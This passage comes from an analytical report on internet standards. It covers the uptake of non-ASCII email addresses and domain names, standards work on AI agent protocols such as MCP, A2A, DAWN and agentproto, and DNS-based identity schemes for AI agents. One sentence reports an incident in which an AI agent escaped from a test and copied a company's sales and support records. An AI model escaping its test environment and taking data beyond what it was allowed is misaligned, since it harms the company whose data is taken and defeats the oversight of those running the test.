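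The calculation also treats the links as equally likely to fail. If 14 percent of forms accept Anita's address, at most 14 percent of sign-ups can succeed, however good the mail servers are. But her own mail server almost certainly works, because she couldn't have the address otherwise.

Anita also needs her address to work in more than one place. Even the short new endings, accepted 97 percent of the time, have only about a 74 percent chance of working at every one of ten unrelated sites. If a single bank or airline refuses her address, she has to keep an ASCII one as well, and she may as well use that everywhere.

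A picture's provenance record faces a similar chain when people pass it between platforms.

### Why uptake has been slow

The theory of standards predicts slow adoption when one company does the work and others benefit, and there is good evidence of that here. ICANN's group for internet providers, the ISPCP, described this work in its *Public Comment on Guidelines for Advancing Universal Acceptance (UA) Adoption* (2026). Providers have built their systems over decades assuming that addresses are in ASCII. To change this, they may have to alter mail servers, billing, support tickets and control panels together. Afterwards, their support staff get calls from customers whose messages failed because of somebody else's software. The ISPCP also reports that spam filters trained mostly on ASCII mail may penalise non-ASCII addresses. The provider does all this for a few customers, most of whom already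 have another address.

A company also gains little by acting alone. In the example with four links, perfecting one link raises the chance of success from 41 to 51 percent. A study that UASG began in 2017 put the economic opportunity at $9.8 billion. If individual companies could have collected much of that, more of them would have fixed their forms by now.

Nobody can compel software makers to accept names in every script, but that can't be the main reason so few do. Nobody compelled websites to accept the new short endings either, and 97 percent of them do. Those endings usually required only a small change, such as deleting an out-of-date list, and companies that sold the names had a strong reason to press for it. The same websites faced no enforcement in either case, so the gap between 97 and 14 percent must come mostly from differences in demand and in the work required.

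Demand is low. Only 22 of the applications that ICANN revealed in October 2026 were for endings in other scripts, though the number rose after ICANN confirmed the list in November, according to CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026). India has 15 endings in its own scripts, covering all 22 official languages, but these have just over 300,000 registrations in total, according to the ccNSO's slides.

These figures cannot show how much demand there would be if the names worked everywhere. ICANN's draft *Guidelines for Advancing Universal Acceptance (UA) Adoption* (2026) describes a similar deadlock among suppliers, in which makers of basic software wait for their customers to ask for support, while the customers wait for the software to provide it.

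But some of the missing demand may never appear. An address in Devanagari is awkward to give to a colleague who reads only Tamil, and many sites now let people log in with a phone number. The *IDN Market Report 2026* (2026) from EURid, the .eu registry, concludes that technical readiness is no longer the primary challenge for domain names in other scripts, and that growth will depend more on awareness and trust. Among industry respondents, 42 percent expected no significant change in the market. The report's conclusion is convincing for domain names, which browsers handle well, but less convincing for email, since most forms still reject addresses in other scripts.

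Registries may also neglect their own names. In CircleID's *Universal Acceptance Day and the Long Arc of Multilingualism* (2026), Sophia Bekele, who lost the contest to run .africa, blames its registry for low sales. The domain had about 55,000 active names in early 2026, for a continent of 1.5 billion people. Bekele calls it misleading to blame software, because .africa is in ASCII. She defines universal acceptance too narrowly, since the term also covers long endings, which a tenth of the global websites UASG tested still rejected. But a 10 percent rejection rate can hardly explain sales that low, so she is probably right that software is not the main problem for .africa.

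The domain industry's own systems are evidence for her more general complaint. The IETF recently published a standard that lets people give a registry an email address in any script when they register a domain. They still have to give an ASCII address too, so someone who buys a name in Devanagari needs an email address in Latin script. In March 2026, Gulbrandsen knew of no registry or registrar that had implemented the standard.

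Cost and weak demand together explain most of the pattern, and they reinforce each other. Each time a form rejects Anita, the next developer has less reason to think that people like her exist.

### Web fonts and accessibility

Some voluntary standards spread much faster. Web fonts let a site send its own typeface to the visitor's browser instead of relying on the few that every device has. HTTP Archive's *2025 Web Almanac*, a yearly study of how people build websites, reports that most sites still used that small set in 2011. More than half used web fonts by 2015, and around 75 percent did by 2020. The 2025 edition treats web fonts as normal and covers which ones sites choose.

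A designer who adds a web font sees the benefit the same afternoon, on a site the designer's own client is paying for. If a visitor's browser can't load the font, it shows an ordinary one and the page still works. Anita's email address has no such fallback. Support for domain names, which can fall back to their ASCII form, has spread more widely than any other part of universal acceptance.

Web accessibility, which means building websites that disabled people can use, is a closer comparison to universal acceptance, because the site's owner pays for the work and much of the benefit goes to people the owner may never hear from. The World Wide Web Consortium published its first accessibility guidelines in 1999, and adoption was mostly voluntary for the next quarter of a century. The European Union gave many websites and apps until June 2025 to comply with a technical standard (HTTP Archive 2025,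 accessibility chapter). This suggests that awareness campaigns alone won't do much for names in other scripts. It doesn't prove that a law would work, because regulators have had little time to enforce the European one.

### ICANN's 2026 guidelines

When UASG's ten years ended, ICANN changed its approach. In August 2025 it set up an expert group with members from the Unicode Consortium, UNESCO, the World Wide Web Consortium and ICANN's own communities. Meta was the only large consumer technology company with a member, according to ICANN's *Advancing Universal Acceptance Adoption* (2026). The group published 45 draft guidelines in February 2026, and CircleID reported the final version on 9 September.

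The draft guidelines on universal acceptance advise ICANN to start with the basic software that other programs depend on, because an app can't accept an address if the code library underneath rejects it. They recommend first fixing shared functions such as checking addresses, signing in and filtering spam. They also advise ICANN to talk to large companies about revenue and growth, and to volunteers about the good their work does. Governments could make universal acceptance a condition of their contracts with suppliers.

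Thirty-seven people and organisations commented on the guidelines. Most were supportive, but ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) records several doubts about whether the guidelines would lead to action. Two commenters noted the voluntary tone and the reliance on companies to report their own progress. Others asked who would be responsible for carrying out the guidelines. The noncommercial users' group warned that addressing so many audiences without a clear order of work put the whole effort at risk.

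The ISPCP wanted yearly targets, public scores for registries and registrars, and money for under-resourced code libraries. Funding the libraries is probably the most practical of these proposals. Many of the libraries that check email addresses have only one or two volunteer maintainers, and a correction to one library can reach thousands of websites without each site's developers having to learn about scripts such as Devanagari.

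Seven commenters asked for guidance on AI tools that write software. The ISPCP is concerned that these tools will copy the ASCII-only checks common in existing code and spread them faster than people did. The same tools could spread correct code just as fast. Anyone can check a coding tool by asking it for a sign-up form and entering an address like Anita's. Gulbrandsen also sees a use for AI in suggesting test cases in scripts that a developer can't read or type.

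ICANN does have some power over one group, the registries and registrars that sign its contracts. The draft suggests that ICANN consider preparing a report on how well they support universal acceptance, and explore policies that would reward them for doing so. Such a report is the first step towards a binding policy, though the registries and registrars could deny that policy a supermajority.

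## Agent interoperability standards observed in the making

Testers could measure universal acceptance because engineers had finished the standards years earlier. Protocols for AI agents are at a much earlier stage. Companies are still choosing where to develop them, and engineers are still arguing about what they should cover. The records of this work can't show whether anyone will use the protocols, but they include abandoned plans and objections that are still unanswered, which histories of successful standards tend to leave out.

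### One business trip, two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI agent to tools such as calendars and databases. The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects one agent to another.

Suppose Priya asks her company's AI agent to book a flight and a hotel for a meeting in Lisbon. The agent first needs her free dates. Her calendar has an MCP server, a program that offers a tool's functions to agents in a standard form:

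1. The agent's software requests a list of functions. The server returns each function's name, a description in ordinary language, and the information it needs.
2. The AI model reads the descriptions, picks "find free dates" and fills in Priya's name and the month.
3. The software sends this request to the server, which looks up the calendar and returns the dates.

The calendar's maker did not have to know which AI model Priya's company uses. The hotel is more complicated, because it has its own agent, which may have questions. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes how such an exchange works:

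1. Priya's agent fetches the hotel's "agent card" from a standard address on the hotel's website. The card lists what the hotel's agent can do, where to send messages and how to log in.
2. Priya's agent logs in and asks for a room on the free dates.
3. The hotel's agent opens a task with its own identifier and marks it "submitted", then "working". If only a twin room is left, it can change the status to "input required" and wait for an answer.
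4. The hotel's agent returns a confirmation and marks the task "completed". A completed task accepts no more messages.

Priya's agent receives only what the hotel's agent returns. The hotel's agent may use MCP to check the hotel's room database, but Priya's agent would not detect this.

A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) calls MCP the "vertical" layer and A2A the "horizontal" one, but the division is less clear in practice. According to Rijo, the advertising industry's IAB Tech Lab (no relation to the Internet Architecture Board) has built example agents that mainly use MCP, and use A2A for conversational queries. If the hotel offered its booking system as an MCP server, Priya's agent might not need A2A. The two protocols partly compete, although their supporters usually present them as complementary.

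### From two companies to one foundation

Google and Anthropic both gave their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. Google gave it A2A in June 2025, two months after announcing the protocol. Anthropic kept MCP for about a year, then gave it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation. A2A joined the same body in August 2026.

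The announcement of that move promises "neutral governance" and protection from control by a single vendor, but it does not mention votes or fees. Member companies pay dues to the Agentic AI Foundation. Under the Linux Foundation's usual arrangement, the highest-paying members each get a board seat. The board controls the budget and admits new projects, while each project decides what goes into its own specification.

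When Anthropic handed over MCP, a small group of core maintainers decided on changes, and lead maintainers who had created the protocol at Anthropic could veto them. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Salesforce, had seats on A2A's steering committee after IBM joined in August 2025. Anyone can propose a change to either protocol on a public website, but no seats are reserved for groups such as hotels or travellers.

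These transfers resemble the handover of the IANA functions, but the US government stopped taking part in changes to the root zone, whereas Anthropic and Google kept writing the protocols they had given away. The transfers do stop either company from taking its protocol back. A change that MCP's maintainers adopted over Anthropic's objection would be a stronger sign of independence, but no such case is well known.

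Adoption is hard to judge. By December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot could all use the protocol. A2A Protocol counts more than 150 organisations backing A2A, and the three largest cloud companies support it. But Rijo reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. Both figures can be right, because a company can back a protocol without using it. Neither figure measures how often agents from different companies hand work to one another, which is the main purpose of A2A.

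### The IETF considers a working group

IETF participants began discussing agent protocols while A2A was still new. According to the IETF, two of them held a side meeting at the Montreal meeting in November 2025 with a rough draft charter. In January 2026 Raggett, who works on web standards, summarised a later version, which proposed using existing protocols such as A2A as a baseline for a new IETF protocol. By July the proponents planned instead to leave MCP and A2A unchanged and write a "session" protocol that both could run on.

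IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), the slides for a session in Vienna on 23 July, uses a business trip to explain the need for a common session protocol. Suppose Priya's agent has hired a travel agency's agent, which deals with an airline's agent and a hotel's. Her cousin in Lisbon then offers her a room, so she says aloud, "Cancel the hotel, keep the flight." The cancellation has to pass through two companies, reach the right booking and overtake any large file still on its way. The proponents argued that the usual web protocols cannot do this well, and that without a common one for sessions, each agent system would handle it differently.

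The session was a BOF, one of the IETF's exploratory meetings. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) gives the results of eight shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
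| Is the proposed scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the proposed deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you help write or review documents? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

If the same people answered the questions about scope and about forming a group, at least 68 of them rejected the scope but still wanted a group. They may have expected to fix the charter later, or wanted the IETF to have a role in AI whatever the charter said. One participant warned against losing the idea "in a sea of not being a working group".

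The difference between the 137 people willing to write or review and the 42 willing to implement also needs careful interpretation, because the chairs added the implementation question during the session and only 110 people answered it, compared with 194 for the question about writing. Forty-two implementers would be plenty for a new protocol if they followed through. It matters more whether they include the companies whose products already use MCP and A2A, which a show of hands does not reveal.

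A co-chair used an AI agent to compile the draft minutes from the note-takers' text, the chat log and the slides, and asked participants to correct them. The chairs described the results as non-binding. The totals come from the IETF's meeting software and are probably right, but the names attached to particular remarks are less certain.

### Objections to the session protocol

Santosh Pallagatti, a participant, objected that MCP and A2A already manage sessions and context at scale, and asked why their developers would rebuild them on top of something from the IETF. Another participant pointed out that A2A already has an identifier that links related tasks. A2A also has a command to cancel a task. Priya's cancellation could therefore work today if every company in the chain used A2A and passed the request on properly, but not if the travel agency used something else to reach the hotel.

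MCP was also moving away from sessions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that the version dated 28 July, five days after the Vienna session, removed the opening handshake and made the protocol stateless. Each request now carries what the server needs to answer it, so a company can spread requests across many machines. Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the proponents, argued that MCP's difficulty with sessions was evidence that a new protocol was needed, but it may equally be evidence that most tools don't need them. Looking up a calendar takes one request, while a long voice conversation between several agents may well need more.

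Other participants doubted that the problem had much to do with AI. Brian Trammell said agents were just programs communicating with each other, and that the new element was how quickly they connected to unfamiliar partners. He wanted the group to find the smallest set of functions this required. Ted Hardie suggested dropping the word "session" and working on how context moves between companies, so that MCP's and A2A's developers would not see the protocol as a replacement for their own. Rosenberg found this helpful, which suggests at least part of the dispute was about wording.

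Stephen Farrell was more sceptical, arguing that agents would have to pass complicated information about what each was allowed to do, and that nobody had yet shown this could be done safely. He suggested waiting for someone else to build a working example and then filling the gaps. Others disliked the proposed "framework" document, which would describe how the protocols fit together. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that was arguably never deployed.

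The critics had the better case on scope. The proponents showed that cancelling part of a trip can be awkward, but not that the people who run MCP and A2A wanted the IETF to solve the problem. It was encouraging, though, that an MCP developer had suggested a change to the charter.

*Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) lists the nine proponents. Three gave addresses at Huawei and one each at Alibaba, Nokia and China Mobile. The other three gave personal addresses, though the minutes place two of them at Cisco. None gave an address at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Companies that build networks were therefore proposing a layer beneath protocols that AI and cloud companies control. This helps explain why Pallagatti asked what the AI and cloud companies would gain. It doesn't make the proposal wrong, since network companies know a lot about keeping calls connected.

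The session ended with plans to revise the scope on a new mailing list. In October, another group's charter named agentproto as an example of a working group to coordinate with. IETF organisers also listed it as related work on the agenda for a November session about auditing agents. These later documents leave it unclear whether the steering group has approved a charter for agentproto.

### DAWN and the discovery of agents

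Before Priya's agent can read the hotel's agent card, it has to find out that the hotel has an agent and where the card is. The IETF held a similar meeting about this problem, called discovery, two days before the agentproto session. That meeting produced a result much faster, and an approved working group followed on 22 October 2026.

The DAWN group narrowed its plans, and the expansion of its acronym changed accordingly. In July, DAWN stood for "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities", according to APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026). By October it stood for "Discovery of Agents With Names".

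At the July session, participants disagreed mainly about how far discovery should reach. According to the IETF (2026) notes, Eric Rescorla asked whether DAWN was meant to answer questions such as who on the internet can translate French into English, and he thought discovery on that scale was not plausible. Rosenberg called it unsolvable and wanted to limit discovery to one organisation. Usama Sardar objected to leaving trust out of scope, because some agents on the open internet would be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the area director, insisted on a narrow scope so that the group would not attempt too much.

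IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the approved charter, mostly follows Rescorla and Rosenberg. A program will be able to request a minimum of public information about an agent, such as its type, how to reach it, which protocol it speaks and which services it offers. The charter covers three settings:

- A local network. A visitor's agent could find all the agents in a shop.
- One organisation. An employee's agent could find the agents that the employer provides.
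- Organisations that already trust one another. A customer's agent could find all the agents of example.org over the public internet.

The group will consider the DNS as a basis for its protocol. It must protect the information from tampering in transit. It may not manage agents' identities, judge which agents deserve trust, catalogue detailed capabilities, rank agents or search the wider internet.

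Priya's agent could therefore find the booking agent of a hotel chain that has a contract with her company. DAWN would not help it find a quiet hotel near the meeting, or show whether an unfamiliar hotel's agent is honest. The narrow scope is a reasonable answer to Sardar, because companies with a contract have usually checked each other already. But someone will still have to search and rank unfamiliar agents, and a search engine or AI company that does so could decide which hotels get customers. DAWN would not limit that power, much as the DNS does not limit Google's power over web search.

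The remaining task may also be too easy. Rescorla complained that the group would solve the simple part, which seemed to fit the DNS, and had no plan for anything difficult. Another participant compared the task to finding a printer on an office network, for which a standard already exists. Steven Mih raised the separate problem that many of the agents being built have no domain name. If DAWN relies on the DNS, their owners may need to get one.

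DAWN went from meeting to charter in three months, which suggests that a narrow mandate makes agreement easier, although two groups are too few to prove it. DAWN's subject may also have been easier, since hardly anyone makes money from the format of a directory entry, while several companies have already built their own ways of managing sessions.

### Who else is working on agents

In March 2026 the IETF held a session mainly to list the various efforts and find out which of them belonged there. Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* mentions work at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the Linux Foundation and 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks. The main bodies now divide the subject roughly as follows:

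| Body | Main work related to agents |
|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP, A2A and a shared list of terms |
| IETF | Discovery, authentication and permissions, and possibly sessions |
| W3C | Agents on the web, partly through a community group on agent protocols |
| 3GPP | What agents will need from 6G mobile networks |
| ITU, a UN agency | Standards for telecommunications networks |
| ISO | How organisations manage AI systems |
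| NIST, a US government agency | Guidance on agents' security and identity |

In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the two bodies than readers might expect. At the IETF, for example, one group is working on how publishers can state whether AI systems may use their content, and another on how automated visitors can prove their identity to a website. Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, follows these groups closely, and her conclusion is convincing for the two bodies she examined. But the most obvious overlap is between the IETF and the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A's agent cards already provide a form of discovery, and the agentproto proponents wanted to manage context that A2A also manages.

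DAWN and A2A could still fit together. A2A's specification puts the card at a standard web address but does not define how an agent should search a registry of cards. DAWN could standardise how agents find the card and leave the card itself to A2A.

Some people take part in several venues, which makes accidental duplication less likely. Lionel Morand of Huawei helped propose agentproto. He also co-wrote *AI Agent protocols for 6G systems* (Stephan, Schott and colleagues, 2025) with people from Deutsche Telekom, Telefonica and China Mobile, which brought 3GPP's requirements for agents to the IETF. In the W3C's community group, Chang (2025) reported discussions about using the OpenID Foundation's work on identity with A2A, and preparations for the IETF's Montreal meeting. Arnaud Taddei urged the agentproto proponents to use the ITU's work.

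Chinese companies have so far mostly taken part in these efforts rather than opposed them. Alibaba, Huawei and China Mobile all helped propose agentproto, and an Alibaba engineer told the Vienna session that her company was deploying MCP. Separate Chinese projects also exist, but Chang brought the one he leads to the W3C. These records contain little evidence so far of a split into Chinese and American agent protocols, though one is possible.

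The bodies mostly divide the work among themselves, which makes it harder for people outside large companies to take part. Huawei can send someone to each body, but a hotel association that wanted a say in how agents make bookings would have to follow the Agentic AI Foundation for messages, DAWN for discovery, and several other groups for identity and payment.

### Foundations and consensus bodies

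A2A shows how fast a foundation can work. Version 1.0 appeared on 12 March 2026, 352 days after the first code on 25 March 2025. That is less than half the average time for the IETF standards in Simcoe's data. The comparison is rough because his data stop at 2003, but companies could use A2A well before version 1.0.

Some of that speed came from putting off decisions that later broke people's software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* warns developers that the new version changed how messages are written, so that a task's status of "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". If the hotel upgraded before Priya's company did, her agent might no longer recognise the status of its own booking. MCP's July version also broke with earlier ones. The Unicode Consortium made similar changes in its early years, which were tolerable because few Unicode files existed. MCP and A2A have less time to make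 such changes because companies are adopting them quickly.

Grace Rachmany raised the opposite concern at the agentproto session, asking how quickly the IETF could change course if the framework it chose turned out to be wrong. A slow process could produce a careful standard for a type of agent that developers no longer build.

Openness is harder to compare because the arrangements are open in different ways. Anyone can read A2A's code, copy it under its licence and suggest changes. A small hotel's programmer may find it easier to report a fault there than to follow an IETF mailing list. But the steering committee or maintainers decide what to do, and they don't have to answer every objection. At the IETF, critics got 124 people to reject the proposed scope in front of its sponsors, and the chairs had to reopen it. The IETF also allows appeals, though these may be of limited use.

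The right to copy the code offers only limited protection against capture. If the companies on A2A's steering committee made a change that suited large booking sites and hurt small hotels, the hotels could legally start their own version, but it would be of little use unless the booking sites' agents supported it too. Copying works much better for ordinary software, which people can use without anyone else adopting their version.

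The IETF is vulnerable in a different way, because a company can send many people to a meeting. The minutes do not show who employed the 154 people who supported a working group. Rough consensus offers some protection, and the proponents' scope was not approved despite their numbers.

The choice of venue broadly fits Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping. The owners of two popular protocols went to a foundation that left their developers in charge, while the sponsors of a less established idea faced tougher review at the IETF. Habit could explain the choice just as well, since network companies have taken their proposals to the IETF for decades.

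The two kinds of body can share the work. Companies are already shipping MCP and A2A while IETF groups negotiate, much as in Farrell and Saloner's mixed system. At the DAWN session, Hardie gave probably the best advice on combining the two approaches. He told the group to find out what companies already publish about their agents, see which parts people use successfully, and turn those into a format everyone's software can read.

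## Naming and identifying AI agents, and the contest for .agent

DAWN's charter excludes agent identity, so others are working on how to show who is behind an agent. Domain companies have written several of the proposals, which store the necessary information in the DNS. Meanwhile, 13 applicants have asked ICANN for the right to run .agent. The two efforts are largely separate, because a company can give its agent a checkable identity under a .com name it already owns.

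### Four questions about forty bookings

Suppose the agent that made forty false bookings at a small hotel had used the name booker.acmetravel.example. The hotel would have four questions:

- What is the agent called? The DNS keeps names unique, so nobody else's agent can have this one.
- Who controls the name? Software can test whether the agent really belongs to whoever runs acmetravel.example.
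- What may the agent do? A customer may have authorised it to book one room, not forty.
- Who is liable? It could be Acme Travel, the customer or the company that wrote the agent. That depends on contracts and the law, and a court may have to decide.

The DNS proposals mostly deal with the first two questions. They can help with the fourth by giving the hotel somebody to contact, but they can't settle who has to pay. Without a contact, a victim may need luck to find out whose agent was responsible. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, the company learned whose AI agent had copied its sales and support records only after a security researcher came forward and admitted that the agent had escaped from a test.

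### How the Agent Name Service works

The most elaborate of the proposals is the Agent Name Service (ANS). Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, described it in an Internet-Draft that April. Suppose a hotel in Lisbon wants to register version 1.0.0 of its booking agent, which it runs at agent.harbourhotel.example:

1. The hotel sends the agent's domain name, its version number and at least one address for reaching it to a registration authority, an organisation that checks and records agents.
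2. The authority gives the hotel a code to publish in its DNS records or on its web server. Only someone who controls the domain should be able to do this. Websites already prove control this way when they get certificates.
3. The hotel gets two certificates, which are signed files that tie a name to a cryptographic key. The server certificate comes from an ordinary public issuer and covers the domain. The identity certificate covers the versioned name, ans://v1.0.0.agent.harbourhotel.example. Industry rules forbid public issuers to certify names in this form, so a private issuer has to do it.
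4. The authority adds the registration to a transparency log, a public list that lets anyone detect whether the operator has altered or removed an earlier entry.
5. The hotel publishes DNS records that show which protocol the agent uses and where to find its log entry.

Another agent that wants to book a room can then choose how much to check. A "Bronze" check covers only the server certificate. "Silver" also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the DNS, and "Gold" adds a check of the log. These levels describe what the booking agent checked, so the hotel cannot advertise itself as a Gold agent.

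Each change to the agent's software or capabilities needs a new version number and a new registration. If version 1.0.1 turns out to be faulty, the hotel has to register the 1.0.0 code again as 1.0.2 and revoke 1.0.1.

The log therefore records which version the hotel declared, and when. It doesn't prove that the hotel is running that version. Courtney and colleagues list such proof, which would need secure hardware or new cryptographic methods, as future work. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Sine (2026) writes that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which helped write the standard. The April draft does not support his claim. Its monitoring service compares the records an agent's owner has published with those in the log, and a dishonest owner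 could change the code without changing either set of records.

### DNSid: one record for the responsible party

Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, proposes a narrower scheme in which the owner publishes a single signed text record in the DNS under the agent's name. The record gives the domain of the organisation or person who is accountable for the agent, and links to that party's keys and to the agent's keys, current status and history log.

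To check the hotel's agent, a visitor would:

1. fetch the record and confirm that none of the required parts is missing;
2. get the hotel's public key and verify the signature on the record;
3. connect to the agent and check its ordinary website certificate;
4. look in the log for the entry that created the identity, which both the hotel's key and the agent's key must have signed;
5. confirm that the hotel has not retired or revoked the agent.

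The double signature prevents an organisation from claiming someone else's agent unless whoever holds the agent's key cooperates. It also lets the agent routinely replace its own key while the hotel keeps the power to revoke the identity.

DNSid's main advantage is that its log keeps a history. Ihsanullah gives the example of an agent that signs a financial report and then shuts down, months before an auditor wants to know who was responsible. The DNS shows only the present state of a domain, and the website that held the agent's keys may no longer exist. The log must keep the old keys, or a lasting way to retrieve them, so that the auditor can still verify the signature.

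DNSid might be less helpful to the hotel with the forty false bookings. If a platform runs agents for thousands of customers, DNSid identifies the platform, which has to find the customer in its own records. The domain owner's identity may also be hidden from the public, in which case the hotel would need help from the registrar or a court. Ihsanullah regards this as a benefit for privacy, and it can be, but it can also make the accountable party hard to reach.

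### DNS-AID, Verisign's records and Groundmark

DNS-AID, which the network company Infoblox first developed, is mainly for finding agents. An organisation publishes a DNS record containing an agent's protocol and connection details under a name such as _chatbot._mcp._agents.example.com. According to Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS*, other software can look up the name directly, search by capability or go through a domain's index of agents. DNS-AID uses existing types of DNS record and relies on DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that lets software detect forged DNS answers.

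Verisign has proposed two new types of record instead. *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a survey of the field by the German trade newsletter Domain Brief, explains that AIDISCA would hold an agent's protocol, capabilities, address and cryptographic data, while AIINDEX would list the domain names where such records can be found. New record types can be tidier than general-purpose text, but ordinary customers can't use them until DNS software and hosting companies' control panels support them.

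*DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026) describes Groundmark, which needs no registration authority. An agent's owner publishes the agent's public key in a DNS text record for the owner's domain. The agent signs each web request with the matching private key, so the website can check that the domain's owner approved the agent. An outside service can also vouch for the owner's details. Domain Brief reports that this service must disclose how it checked them, which Noss considers the main difference from the other proposals.

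| Proposal | What a successful check proves | Whom the visitor has to trust | What happens if the domain is sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | Control of the domain, and which version the owner registered | The registration authority, certificate issuers and log operator | The authority must revoke the old registration once it detects the change |
| DNSid | Which domain holder answers for the agent | The domain holder's keys, website certificates and the log | The log keeps the old history, but there is no standard way to transfer responsibility |
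| DNS-AID | The domain published these details about the agent | The DNS and its signatures | The new owner can replace the records |
| Verisign's record types | The domain published these details about the agent | The DNS and its signatures | The new owner can replace the records |
| Groundmark | A key published under the domain signed the request | The DNS and any service that vouches for the owner | The new owner can publish a different key |

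None of these proposals needs a second root zone, because they all use names in the existing DNS.

ANS could still create a new central point of control. Visitors can verify identity certificates only if their software trusts the private issuers. Courtney and colleagues want many registration authorities to compete, with a shared list of those that comply with the rules. Whoever keeps that list could exclude an authority and, with it, all of its customers' agents. The April draft left fees, name allocation, dispute resolution and control of the top-level certificates to a future paper. ICANN has dealt with much the same questions since 1998.

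### When a domain changes hands

Suppose the Lisbon hotel closes and its owner forgets to renew harbourhotel.example. A fraudster registers the domain and starts an agent there, hoping to profit from the hotel's reputation.

A Bronze check would not help, because the fraudster can get a valid server certificate. A Gold check should fail at once, because the new certificate would not match the one in the log. The registration authority also retests domain control at each renewal and new version, and monitors the public record of who owns the domain. If it detects a new owner, it must revoke the old registration. Courtney and colleagues set a target of less than 24 hours for detecting changed DNS records, so the fraudster could still collect a few deposits from less careful visitors in that time.

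With DNSid, the fraudster could not forge the hotel's signatures in the log, and a new identity would have no history. But if another hotel company buys the business and takes over responsibility for the agent, it has no standard way to show that the agent's record should continue. Ihsanullah leaves such transfers to later work.

Company sales are harder to detect than domain sales. Sine describes a business that uses an AI agent to compare suppliers. One supplier buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. He says ANS would solve this problem. But if the supplier buys the whole company that owns the domain, the domain's registered holder can stay the same, and every check of domain control would still pass. To discover the conflict of interest, the customer would need to find out who owns the company through company registers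 and contracts.

### A valid name and a dishonest agent

Now suppose the hotel is still open, and the fraudster registers harbour-hotel.example, with a hyphen. The fraudster controls this domain, so the registration authority issues the certificates and logs the fraudster's agent. A traveller's agent runs a Gold check, which passes, and pays a €400 deposit for a room that doesn't exist.

Every ANS check correctly showed that the agent belonged to harbour-hotel.example, but the traveller wanted to know whether that was the real hotel. Courtney and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a company's payment agent has to decide whether to send $50,000 to a party that may be impersonating its supplier. If a signed contract gives the supplier's correct domain, the agent can compare it with the domain ANS verified. ANS provides useful protection in that case, but much less when the company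 is dealing with a stranger.

Courtney and colleagues describe their registration authority as answering only "Who are you?" They leave good management and good behaviour to two further layers, outside audits and scores based on an agent's past transactions. Owners may, but need not, add a certificate or company number that ties the domain to a legal organisation. DNSid likewise excludes any judgement about whether the responsible party is trustworthy.

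The scores may matter more than the names. Most software would probably use a score from a service rather than investigate each hotel. That service could ruin a hotel by mistake or favor hotels that pay it. Infoblox (2026), in a joint announcement with GoDaddy, opposed proprietary scores controlled by a single company, and Courtney and colleagues would let several services compete. Competition helps only if software makers offer a choice of scores.

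### Identity and permission without a new naming system

Other engineers identify the running program instead of relying on a public name. The IETF's WIMSE group works on identity for workloads, meaning individual running copies of a program. A company's system checks where the program is running and gives it a credential that may last only minutes. This suits an agent that starts, answers one question and disappears, since nobody would want to register a domain name for it. It works best within one organisation or between organisations that have agreed to accept each other's credentials. A hotel that has never dealt with the company would not know whether to trust its credentials.

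OAuth, an established standard, lets people give software limited permission to use their accounts. Suppose Priya lets her company's agent manage her account with a hotel chain. She logs in to the chain's website and approves access to bookings but not to her saved payment card. The chain gives the agent a token, a piece of data that carries these limits and expires after a set time. The agent never receives her password, and Priya can withdraw the permission later. If the agent passes work to another agent, an extension of OAuth allows the first token to be exchanged for a new one that names both Priya and the agent acting for her.

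OAuth comes closer than ANS to preventing the forty bookings, but only if the permission is specific enough. A token that allows "bookings" allows all forty unless the hotel sets a limit. Courtney and colleagues expect the methods to work together, with the certificate identifying the agent and a separate token carrying the person's permission. Ihsanullah also places OAuth and workload identity in different layers from DNSid, so not all of them compete.

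Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, helps websites recognise automated visitors. Many bots identify themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy. With Web Bot Auth, a bot signs its requests, and the website verifies the signature with a key that the bot's operator publishes. Groundmark uses the same kind of signature but puts the key in the DNS. Web Bot Auth normally finds the key at a web address, so it also depends on a domain name. A signature lets the hotel block or limit a particular operator's bots without blocking everyone who uses the same cloud company.

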